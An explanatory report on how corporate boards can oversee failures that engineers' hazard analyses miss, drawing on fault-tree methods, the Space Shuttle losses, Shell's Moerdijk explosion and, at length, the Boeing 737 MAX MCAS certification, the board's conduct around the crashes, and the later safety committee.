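# Can boards detect failures that engineers did not foresee? Oversight of high-risk technical systems

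## How engineers list possible failures, and what reaches a board

Hazard analysis is the systematic listing of what could go wrong with a technical system, how badly and how often. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators and oil companies do it before they put a design into service, and regulators rely on the results when deciding whether to approve the design. An unmodelled failure mode is a way of failing that the official analysis omits, or describes so wrongly that the danger is not apparent. The United States lost two Space Shuttles to such failures, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

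Engineers work under managers, and managers under executives. Above them all is the company's board, the directors who are legally responsible for the company and appoint its chief executive. Directors usually meet a handful of times a year and learn most of what they know about the machine from summaries. How could they find a failure that the designers, who are much closer to the machine, did not think of?

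Boards mostly cannot detect an unforeseen failure if that means anticipating problems better than the system's designers. But often someone in the organisation did know about the failure missing from the official analysis, and directors don't need an engineering degree to look for that person. A board's chance of detecting a failure therefore depends on why it is missing, and working that out takes some understanding of how engineers list possible failures.

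### From part to effect, and from accident to causes

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the usual order of work for a system such as an aircraft's flight controls. Engineers first describe the surroundings the system will meet and what it has to do there. They then carry out a hazard analysis, looking for circumstances in which the two together could cause harm. After that they write safety requirements, design the system to meet them, and check the design. These later steps all depend on the list of hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to check a design properly against its safety requirements; the faults were in the requirements, or in the hazard analysis and the assumptions about the world behind it. Checking is also hard for a learned system, whose behaviour comes mainly from training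 on data, because engineers have no firm knowledge of how it will act in a given case.

Engineers commonly use two methods to list possible failures. In failure modes and effects analysis, they take one part at a time, list the ways it can fail, and trace each failure forward to its effect on the whole system. In fault tree analysis, they start with the accident and work backward through its possible causes until they reach broken parts and single human mistakes. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA, compare this second method to a detective reconstructing a crime.

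Take a cooling system with one pump and an identical backup. A failure modes and effects analysis might contain these rows:

| Part | How it fails | Effect | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump | Stops | Backup takes over, cooling continues | Marginal |
| Backup pump | Does not start | None while the main pump runs | Marginal |
| Backup pump, with the main pump already out | Does not start | Cooling lost | Critical |

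An ordinary analysis of this type covers failures one at a time, so it would stop after two rows. The analyst would add the third row only if they thought to assume that one pump had already failed.

The fault tree for the same system has "cooling lost" at the top and, beneath it, an "and" joining the two pump failures. If each pump fails once in every 1,000 times it has to work, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. (A single event that disables both pumps, called a common-cause failure, would make that multiplication invalid.) But suppose the water from both pumps runs through one valve, which a maintenance crew leaves shut once in 1,000 times. The tree should then have an "or" near the top, with the shut valve as a separate route to the accident, and the real chance of losing cooling is about a thousand times the calculated one. If nobody thought of the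 crew's error, the calculation will omit it, even though it ranks the pump failures correctly against each other.

Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree includes only the faults "assessed to be realistic by the analyst". Each tree also covers just one accident, chosen beforehand, so an accident that nobody chooses has no tree. For the Minuteman nuclear missile, analysts drew only three trees, one of them for accidental ignition of the motor.

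Engineers have ways to allow for failures they have not studied. The handbook gives the example of two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. Experience suggests that 90% of failures leave the circuit open, which is harmless because the other amplifier carries on. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring the system down. The remaining 5% are spread over 28 other modes, which the analysts do not investigate. To be on the safe side, they assume that all 28 bring the system down too. The system's chance of failing from a single fault is then 2 in 10,000, and half of that comes from this assumption. The method is sensible, but the 5% allowance is based on long experience with a familiar part. Nobody knows how large the allowance should be for a part that has never been in service.

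### How much the lists miss

Graydon (2023), a NASA safety researcher, calls hazard analysis "guided enumeration" in *Safety expertise matters more than you might think*. Graydon thinks that working through a system piece by piece helps analysts search all of it, but that they may still miss what they do not know to look for. Aviation engineers learned much of what they now look for from things going wrong. In 1982 they found out what volcanic ash does to jet engines, in 1988 that engines react differently to hail than to rain, and in 1989 that debris from one engine could cut three hydraulic systems at once. Lessons like these go into checklists, so hazard analysis is much better at preventing repeated failures than new ones.

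Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, argued that completeness is achievable, because a team can state an objective criterion and then show that it has found every hazard the criterion covers. That seems right within limits, since a team can check that every pump and valve has its rows. Rae (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, replied that risk assessment can also go wrong because something lies outside the bounds of the analysis or because the team misunderstands a hazard it has listed. A criterion that covers only parts would miss the maintenance crew in the pump example.

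*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a fairly careful test of a good team. Before part of a fertiliser plant opened, experienced engineers examined it using HAZOP, a method that asks what happens if a flow, pressure or similar quantity departs from its intended value. Independent reviewers looked for gaps, and the study produced 436 actions. The plant had a hydrogen fire after it started up, and the team had missed one of the causes because it overlooked the need to close a gas supply valve when a particular unit tripped. A second team, less than half the size and unaware of the fire, did foresee that cause using a different method, which examines the commands that people and automatic controllers give as well as broken parts. Leveson developed the second method, and one plant is little evidence of which is better in general. The 436 actions matter more here,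 because directors who received that study would have had every reason to feel reassured.

*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, gives rough estimates of how much risk engineers' analyses miss. It estimates that just before the Shuttle's 25th flight, in which Challenger was destroyed, the true risk of losing the crew was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. For nuclear power, it counts three core-melt accidents in some 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, around four times the rate that the first full-scale risk study had predicted for American reactors. Three accidents are a small sample, and the Shuttle figure comes from a model that engineers rebuilt after both disasters, so it can include only hidden failures that had already come to light. Still, an error of several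 times is large for a number that executives and regulators use to decide whether a system is safe enough.

The same work found that the gap closed as engineers repaired faults that had shown themselves in flight. Across the Shuttle and three older rocket families, the chance of loss halved roughly every 40 flights while hidden faults dominated. Any oversight body is meant to find some of these faults with less harm than finding them in flight.

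### Three kinds of unmodelled failure

Risk researchers sort surprises in a way that helps here. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, and later Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), to which Aven contributed, use much the same division. Put in terms of hazard analysis, it comes to this:

- Nobody knew of the failure.
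- Someone below the board knew, but the analysis did not include it.
- The analysts listed the failure but rated it wrongly.

According to the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association, engineers considered it established until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. Their experiments seemed to confirm this, but used too little gas. A board in the 1950s could have questioned every expert in the country and heard the same wrong answer. But it could have paid for a larger test or insisted on more distance between the gas and people.

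The explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands in 2014 was different, because people elsewhere in the company had already met the problem. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with a liquid, ethylbenzene. Everyone at the plant believed, as tests had once shown, that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst inside. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. Leveson reports that the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion. It is unclear whether the analysts at Moerdijk never received this information, never looked for it, or thought it did not apply to them. In any of those cases, someone senior might have exposed the problem by asking two simple questions, when the reaction was last tested and whether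 anything had happened at other plants.

Both Shuttle losses involved failures that engineers had foreseen but rated wrongly. They knew before the 1986 loss that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets, could fail in the cold, and before the 2003 loss that insulating foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the misjudgement largely to overconfidence after earlier successes and to poor testing of the models that engineers relied on.

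A wrong rating is hard for a board to spot because reports tend to give a probability without the knowledge behind it. The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association illustrates this with two coins. Most people would give a 50% chance of heads both to an ordinary coin and to a strange coin they were not allowed to inspect, but they know almost nothing about the second coin. Formally, a probability is always P(*A* | *K*), the chance of an event *A* given background knowledge *K*, and reports tend to leave out the *K*. The remedy is a second estimate from people who do not share the first team's assumptions. In 1982 a consultancy used engineering judgement to put the chance of losing a Shuttle crew at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight. A year later another firm, making more use of failure data, estimated about 1 in 35. The retrospective estimate for the first flight is about 1 in 12. Board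 members do not need to understand rockets to ask why the first two estimates differ by a factor of roughly 30 or more.

These kinds of failure overlap. When engineers have rated a failure too low, a colleague would often have rated it higher, and in those cases looking for dissent works as well as paying for a second opinion. The claim that nobody knew also deserves some suspicion, because it excuses everyone. Moerdijk would have looked like such a case to anyone who asked only people at the plant.

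### From the engineer to the boardroom

If an engineer does have a worry, it has to pass through a manager, an executive and perhaps a board safety committee (a group of directors who oversee safety for the whole board) before the full board hears of it.

Concerns can be lost at the first handover even when a manager is looking for them. Foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and engineers on the ground wanted pictures of the damage. Linda Ham, the head of the mission management team, heard that someone wanted to request images and spent much of a day asking who it was. By her account, reported in The New York Times (2003), nobody told her, and she never learned of the requests. Spaceflight Now reproduced the accident investigators' finding that the information available during the flight was enough to work out what the foam had done. The investigators also compared Columbia with Challenger,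 and *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes from their list of what went missing both times, including "concerns not voiced, information overlooked or dropped from briefings". NASA has no company board, but its lower levels of management are much like those of any large firm. Doubts are mostly what gets lost there, because an engineer who has a bad feeling but no calculation has little to put on a slide.

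Managers tend to pass executives a risk rating without the reasons behind it. A page of assumptions about catalysts or seals becomes a coloured square on a chart, next to figures for cost and schedule. EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, describes a more extreme case, in which a plant's leaders lost touch with their process-safety staff over several years, until they were making strategic decisions with no safety information. Leaders can also discourage analysis when they dislike the results. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that early in the Apollo programme, somebody calculated the probability of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and the answer was unacceptably low. In response, NASA largely gave up such calculations until after the Challenger accident.

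Less information gets through the last two steps. A safety committee mostly reads papers prepared by executives, who know that the committee is judging them by what the papers contain. The committee then gives the full board a summary, which is unlikely to mention a disagreement among engineers three levels down. Some companies try to get round this with internal audit, a unit independent of management that checks risk controls and reports directly to the board. Internal audit can test whether people carry out the controls on the list, but it has no control to test for a failure that the list leaves out.

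The report to the board lists the ten largest risks with their ratings. A failure that engineers did not model is not on the list, and directors have no sign that it is missing.

### What a board can do about it

Official guidance is firm that directors have a role in overseeing safety. In its *Best Practice Guidance for Corporate Boards of Directors and Executives*, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, tells directors of offshore oil companies to ensure that effective safety management systems exist. *Corporate governance for process safety*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, encourages every director and chief executive of a major-hazard company to test their own knowledge against a set of questions. Directors also need the power to act on what they know, because their legal duty to pay attention would mean little without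 it.

Asking questions is the easiest power for directors to use. A director can question anyone in the company, including an engineer whose manager is not in the room, and this is the obvious tool when someone below the board already knows of a problem. But as Ham's day of inquiries suggests, asking has limits. A junior person may not answer if doing so means coming forward with an objection of their own. If the director instead asks for the three strongest objections to the analysis, whoever holds them, silence at least looks odd.

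Directors can also commission an outside review, which is useful when a failure has been rated wrongly. Against a failure nobody knows about, they can do little except pay for wider margins and tests under realistic conditions. But Benjamin and colleagues point out that full-scale tests of a spacecraft, which can reveal interactions that tests of its parts do not, cost too much to repeat often enough to demonstrate a low probability of disaster.

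A board can also halt a launch, a well or a product without knowing precisely what is wrong. This is the only one of its powers that does not depend on first solving the engineering problem, but it is also the most expensive to use on a hunch. Finally, a board can replace managers, starting with the chief executive. This is too slow to prevent an accident next week, but it affects what the board hears later, because everyone below notices what sort of conduct got a manager dismissed and adjusts what they report. If the board dismisses people for bringing bad news, others will report less of it.

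Two other bodies do related work and are easily confused with the company board. One is the review board, a standing group of experts from outside the design team who examine its safety work. Its members are not necessarily directors. They usually understand the machine far better than directors do, but can usually only advise. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is an example. In 2014 it warned NASA's head and Congress that the real risk of the agency's new rocket and capsule, especially on early flights, "could be significantly higher than the calculated" figure, and it asked for a healthy margin between the calculation and the limit. The panel inferred from the record that the calculation would miss some failures, though it had not found any of them, and reviewers can do about that much when nobody knows what the failures are.

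A regulator is a public authority that can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. It is outside the company and, unlike a review board, can force the company to act, but it relies heavily on what the company submits, which in some industries is a written argument called a safety case. At Moerdijk, the Dutch authorities left Shell to identify its own shortcomings, partly because they lacked resources. Their annual inspections checked that Shell had the right procedures on paper, with a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. Such inspections would not have caught the mistaken belief that the catalyst was harmless.

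## The Boeing 737 MAX: a certified assumption about pilots

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

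The US aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, but they rated this as tolerable because they expected pilots to notice and correct it within seconds. That expectation was a certification assumption, a premise about equipment, people or surroundings that a system's approval depends on.

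### What MCAS did

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. With the new engines, the nose tended to rise when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, was already high. If this angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added MCAS to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

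MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust its angle so that the aircraft holds its course without constant pressure on the control column, which they call trimming. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined Boeing's certification work in 2019. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* describes how MCAS operated:

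1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and the reading passed a threshold that depended on speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with their trim switches. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

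The fourth step does little harm when the sensor works, because the nose comes down and the reading falls. But if the sensor is stuck on a false high reading, the cycle repeats indefinitely.

The 737 MAX has two of these sensors, one on each side. MCAS used only one per flight, switching between them from one flight to the next, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had built MCAS as an extension of the older speed trim system, which had a single channel and could not compare sensors. It had designed an earlier, more cautious MCAS for an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation and with less power, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the column.

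Some engineers at Boeing were uneasy about false sensor readings, according to a stockholder lawsuit whose allegations Zurn (2021) summarised for the Delaware Court of Chancery in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The stockholders alleged that the engineers proposed a feature in 2013 that would have detected false readings, and that managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. They also alleged that an engineer asked in late 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. They counted more than 216 reports of failed angle-of-attack sensors to the FAA between 2004 and 2019.

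MCAS also became more powerful during development. Boeing first intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It would activate only if the aircraft had both a high angle of attack and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. After test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Senior managers on the programme approved the redesign on March 30, 2016, about a year before certification. The g-force condition had also protected against a broken angle-of-attack sensor, which cannot by itself produce a high g-force, so removing the condition meant that one false reading could activate MCAS.

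Boeing did not update its written safety assessment to cover the final software. The FAA later convened experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities to examine the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the assessment covered the software only up to Revision C, which contained high-speed values. Boeing added the low-speed values in Revision D, and the aircraft entered service with Revision E. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was still the critical case. According to the NTSB, Boeing's pilots did fly the fault again in a simulator after the change and concluded that its severity rating should stay the same.

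### From a severity rating to a single sensor

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by its worst likely effect, and the rating determines how rare the failure has to be. These are the usual classes for large aircraft:

| Class | Typical effect | Target: no more often than, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Reduced control or redundancy, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
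| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft or many deaths | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

A catastrophic failure must also never result from a single fault, however unlikely that fault is.

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", so it had to show that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard, which a design with one sensor could do. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the rating was not severe enough to require redundant features such as a second sensor. A "hazardous" rating would have required the failure to be a hundred times less likely, which is difficult to achieve without comparing sensors, and a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a single sensor.

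Boeing rated the fault as hazardous for flight outside the normal range, but argued that the aircraft would be outside it only one time in 1,000. On that basis, the fault itself could occur as often as once in 10,000 hours, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not standard practice. The 1-in-1,000 figure came from guidance on choosing cases for flight tests and was not meant to make a failure look rarer.

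Two other parts of the process could have revealed the problem. Boeing's analysis of how sensor failures would affect the whole aircraft covered only the worst combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor fails completely and the other gives a false reading. The analysts had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so they saw no reason to revisit the analysis when Boeing added MCAS. As a result, nobody worked out what a single false reading would do with MCAS installed. And because the 737 MAX was a modified version of an approved aircraft, its certification concentrated on the changes and whatever they affected. The sensors were the same as on the previous model, and MCAS did not affect them. The rules did not clearly require anyone to examine how the sensors affected MCAS.

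### Four seconds

The "major" rating depended on what pilots would do. Boeing told the NTSB that it had made four assumptions, as it did for all its models: crews would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls; doing so would take no exceptional skill or strength; they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column; and they would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance permitted these assumptions.

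The assumed response time also came from guidance. Test pilots commonly allowed one second to recognise a fault and three to react, and manufacturers adopted the total of four seconds as a design assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the three-second figure came from decades-old guidance, written when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It could find no study to support the FAA's figures. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found substantially longer times, even when the pilots expected the event. Unlike a test pilot, who knows which fault is coming, an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't expect one. The guidance required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second, so Boeing didn't have to justify using one second.

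The redesign of MCAS made the aircraft depend much more on how quickly pilots reacted. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. In four seconds the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome, but in a little over nine seconds it would move the full 2.5 degrees. Flight recorders from the two accidents show first movements of ten and nine seconds. Under the original limit of 0.6 degrees, a movement at the same rate would have ended after about two seconds, however slowly the pilot reacted.

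Boeing had evidence that four seconds was optimistic. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a test, and judged that the result could be catastrophic, as Fortune (2020) reported from the House investigation. According to Zurn's summary of the complaint, Boeing also considered the fault catastrophic in later analyses if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond. Boeing still assumed a four-second response in those analyses. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that Boeing did not change the design or the training in response to what it had learned about slow diagnosis.

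It also assumed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would respond to each within four seconds and return the aircraft to normal trim.

### What the crews faced

When Boeing tested the fault in a simulator, it moved the stabiliser and watched how pilots responded, but it did not simulate the failed sensor that would cause the movement. The NTSB considered this the main weakness of the tests, because the sensor's false reading also set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts indicated that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to work out which of several emergencies they were in, each with its own checklist, while the aircraft pitched towards the ground.

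On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement with the trim switches, but near the end they no longer fully reversed it. The Ethiopian crew followed more of the procedure Boeing expected and apparently used the switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. Shortly before impact the electric trim came back on, apparently because someone had reversed the switches, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. When the power is off, pilots have to turn a wheel by hand to adjust the trim, and the force needed grows with speed and with how far out of trim the aircraft is. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce those forces, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

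The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft while flying to Jakarta. They used the cutout switches to turn off the stabilizer trim motor and landed safely. This flight is the best evidence for Boeing's assumption about pilots, but a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit was the one who recognised the problem. The captain did not record the use of the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

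Investigators also had questions about the airlines' maintenance, and a better-prepared crew might have saved either aircraft. But a safety assessment has to cover the airlines and pilots that will use the aircraft. The three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. In an NTSB statement, the agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described "a gap between the assumptions used to certify the MAX" and the crews' experience.

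The official inquiries largely agreed in substance, though their tone differed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots. The technical review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for modified aircraft, but that those rules dealt poorly with interactions between systems and people. The House committee blamed faulty assumptions, poor transparency at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also thought the regulations were flawed, because an aircraft that complied with them had crashed twice. A director who asked whether the aircraft complied could therefore have received a truthful yes and learned little about whether it was safe.

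### Why the FAA did not catch it

The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. Regulators in many countries use this practice, called delegated certification, because manufacturers employ most of the people who understand the design. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office overseeing it had 45 people, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's airliners.

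The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the plans for certifying the 737 MAX, and later delegated more. It at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed regulators many times about the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the new version in flight tests. But the technical review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the new version, and had spread the information on MCAS across several documents. An FAA engineer could therefore have known that MCAS existed without realising what it could do.

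The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed knew even less. In early 2016, around the time of the redesign, Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual. In November its chief technical pilot wrote to a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator. According to the stockholders' complaint, the pilot still urged the FAA to leave MCAS out of its report on training. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States.

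### The FAA's estimate after the first crash

Zurn recounts that after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS would cause an average of one fatal crash every two to three years if the software wasn't corrected, and that Boeing's own assessment was consistent with this. The target for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion flight hours, which would mean about one every 67 years even if 5,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year.

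The FAA did not ground the aircraft. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the crash, it issued an emergency directive that told operators to add a procedure to their flight manuals for pilots to follow if a false sensor reading caused repeated nose-down movements. The day before, Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin that described these movements without naming MCAS. Boeing was also working on new software, but airlines were still waiting for it when the second aircraft crashed.

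The directive again relied on pilots to recognise the fault and react correctly, this time with better instructions. There was already reason to doubt this would be enough. After a Cypriot airliner crashed in 2005, the FAA had told 737 crews to put on oxygen masks as soon as a particular warning horn sounded. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reports that when the horn later sounded with an FAA inspector in the cockpit, the crew did not put on their masks. The review suggests that after a fatal crash, the FAA should consider accepting only 10% to 25% of the risk it would normally tolerate while waiting for a repair.

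### What Boeing's directors saw

Most of what is publicly known about the board comes from the stockholders' lawsuit. Zurn was deciding whether the case could proceed, and at that stage a judge generally accepts specific allegations as true. The allegations were therefore not tested at trial, though many draw on Boeing's own minutes, emails and board papers.

From 2011 until August 2019 the board had five standing committees, for audit, finance, compensation, special programs, and governance and nominations. None of their charters mentioned airplane safety. The audit committee was responsible for risk in general, but according to the complaint it never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX before the FAA grounded it. The committee oversaw an annual review of the company's main risks, which collected information from every business unit. Boeing's internal auditors used the results to plan their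 work. The review and the audits both concentrated on production and finance. One director, who retired in 2011, said the board had no tools for overseeing safety.

Airplane safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda. When directors heard about safety, it was often the safety of factory workers. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, sent them a monthly summary of the business with a comparison of competitors. Engineers could raise concerns through the Safety Review Board, an internal process that mid-level managers ran and that did not report to directors. In 2018 a senior manager at the 737 factory warned the head of the programme that production pressure was making the work unsafe and said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft, but no such complaint reached the board.

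Boeing's directors approved the 737 MAX in August 2011. They asked about engine options, staff, the schedule and penalties in customer contracts, but three people at the meeting recalled that nobody asked how larger engines might affect safety. The directors could not have asked about MCAS then, because Boeing's engineers had yet to develop the aircraft. But they also gave up their natural opportunity to ask later by authorizing the chief executive of the time to settle the final design without coming back to them.

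Muilenburg first wrote to the board about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened. In half a page, he said the fleet was safe and did not mention MCAS. On November 12 The Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had not told airlines or pilots about the system. After a director forwarded a news summary, Muilenburg told the board that the article was false and blamed the crew. The directors first spoke as a group on November 23, in a call that management described as optional. There are no minutes of the call, but management's notes for it explained MCAS, the false sensor data and the planned software change. A director who joined could probably have learned that one bad sensor could move the tail.

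The agenda for the regular December meeting allotted five minutes to a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. Muilenburg's February summary left out the crash and reported that Boeing's shares had reached a record high. On February 25, 2019, the board decided to put off any investigation of its own until regulators finished theirs, unless it later saw a reason to start sooner. The Ethiopian aircraft crashed 13 days later. According to the complaint, directors did not discuss grounding the fleet until after the FAA had grounded it.

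The directors may have discussed the crash more than the minutes show. Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, later told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. The plaintiffs allege that this is false. Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed because Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor a company's central risks. By then the board had created an aerospace safety committee.

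### What a director could have asked

Boeing's hazard analysis included an unwanted MCAS activation, but the analysts rated its severity wrongly because they misjudged how pilots would respond and had not examined what else a false sensor reading would do in the cockpit. People below the board knew parts of the problem, including the test pilot in 2012 and the engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015, but nobody seems to have put the parts together.

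Before the first crash, a director who knew nothing about MCAS could have asked which dangers on the new aircraft depended on pilots to correct them, how quickly the pilots had to react, and how long the slowest pilot had taken in Boeing's own tests. The question about the slowest pilot is essential. If the director had asked only how quickly pilots had to react, Boeing could have replied that they had four seconds, in line with FAA guidance, and the director would have been satisfied. The technical review later similarly recommended that the FAA examine every hazard rated major where the crew was the main safeguard, and check whether it might actually be catastrophic.

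I don't think the chance of success was very high. An airliner has many hazards that depend on pilots, and a summary for directors could easily have omitted this one. The managers preparing the answer might not have known about it themselves, since the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the programme's chief engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. A director would have done better to ask the test pilots or pay outside experts to investigate.

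After the first crash, the board's task was much easier. A director only had to ask how likely another crash was before the new software was ready. The FAA and Boeing had both estimated this, and either estimate would have alarmed someone with no engineering background. The board could then have pressed Muilenburg to ground the fleet. He later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding it soon after the Lion Air crash.

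### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

Airlines in the United States could not fly the 737 MAX again until November 2020. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesign, the first two safety issues it listed were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands. MCAS now compares both sensors, and it activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA in 2019. It wanted Boeing and other manufacturers to reconsider any assessment that assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, and to account for every alert that might sound at the same time. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, write those methods into its rules, and require cockpit systems that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

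In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and tightens the agency's control over delegated certification. In August 2024 the FAA issued a rule on system safety assessments that makes standards more consistent across aircraft systems, including flight controls, and limits the risk from faults that can stay hidden until something else fails. An advisory group had recommended changes of this kind in 2001, and the technical review had urged the FAA in 2019 to speed them up.

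The 2024 rule does not specify how long a pilot takes to recognise a fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had wanted manufacturers to justify a recognition time for each failure with evidence, allowing for everything else happening in the cockpit. It had also wanted test pilots to wait that long before touching the controls.

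## Boeing's new safety committee and the 2024 door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel at row 26 blew out of the side of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board survived. Alaska Airlines had received the aircraft about three months earlier.

Boeing's board had no committee responsible for airplane safety before the two MAX crashes, but it had one by 2024. This allows an unusual before-and-after comparison. The comparison is rough because Boeing's workforce and output also changed a great deal in those years, and because the crashes stemmed from the airplane's design, while the door-plug blowout stemmed from a factory mistake.

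### What the settlement changed

In November 2021 Boeing settled with the stockholders who had sued its directors over the crashes. The company was to receive $237.5 million, and it committed itself to a set of reforms. Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described them when ruling on a second lawsuit, over the blowout:

- An Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors oversees the safety of Boeing's products, from design and manufacture to maintenance.
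- A new safety organisation inside the company reports to both the chief engineer and this committee.
- At least three directors must have knowledge or experience of aviation, engineering or product safety.
- Different people serve as chief executive and chair of the board.

The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, or about once every six weeks, though three of those meetings fell in the week after the blowout. The full board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time, which the old board had not done.

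The committee received four kinds of report. Risk register reports tracked known safety and quality problems, with measurements and the steps managers were taking. In-service safety reports described recent incidents involving Boeing aircraft and their causes; Boeing aimed to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. A third kind covered progress on the company's safety management system (its procedures for finding hazards, assessing risks and checking that controls work) and included news of Speak Up, a channel for employees' concerns. Special attention reports covered anything else managers thought the committee should consider, such as the amount of rework (repairs to earlier defects).

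The board's audit committee also received a yearly report on legal compliance. In their complaint, the stockholders sorted all this information into seven topics: the workforce, suppliers' defects, debris left in aircraft, rework and work done out of sequence, control of tools and parts, retaliation against employees, and poor record-keeping.

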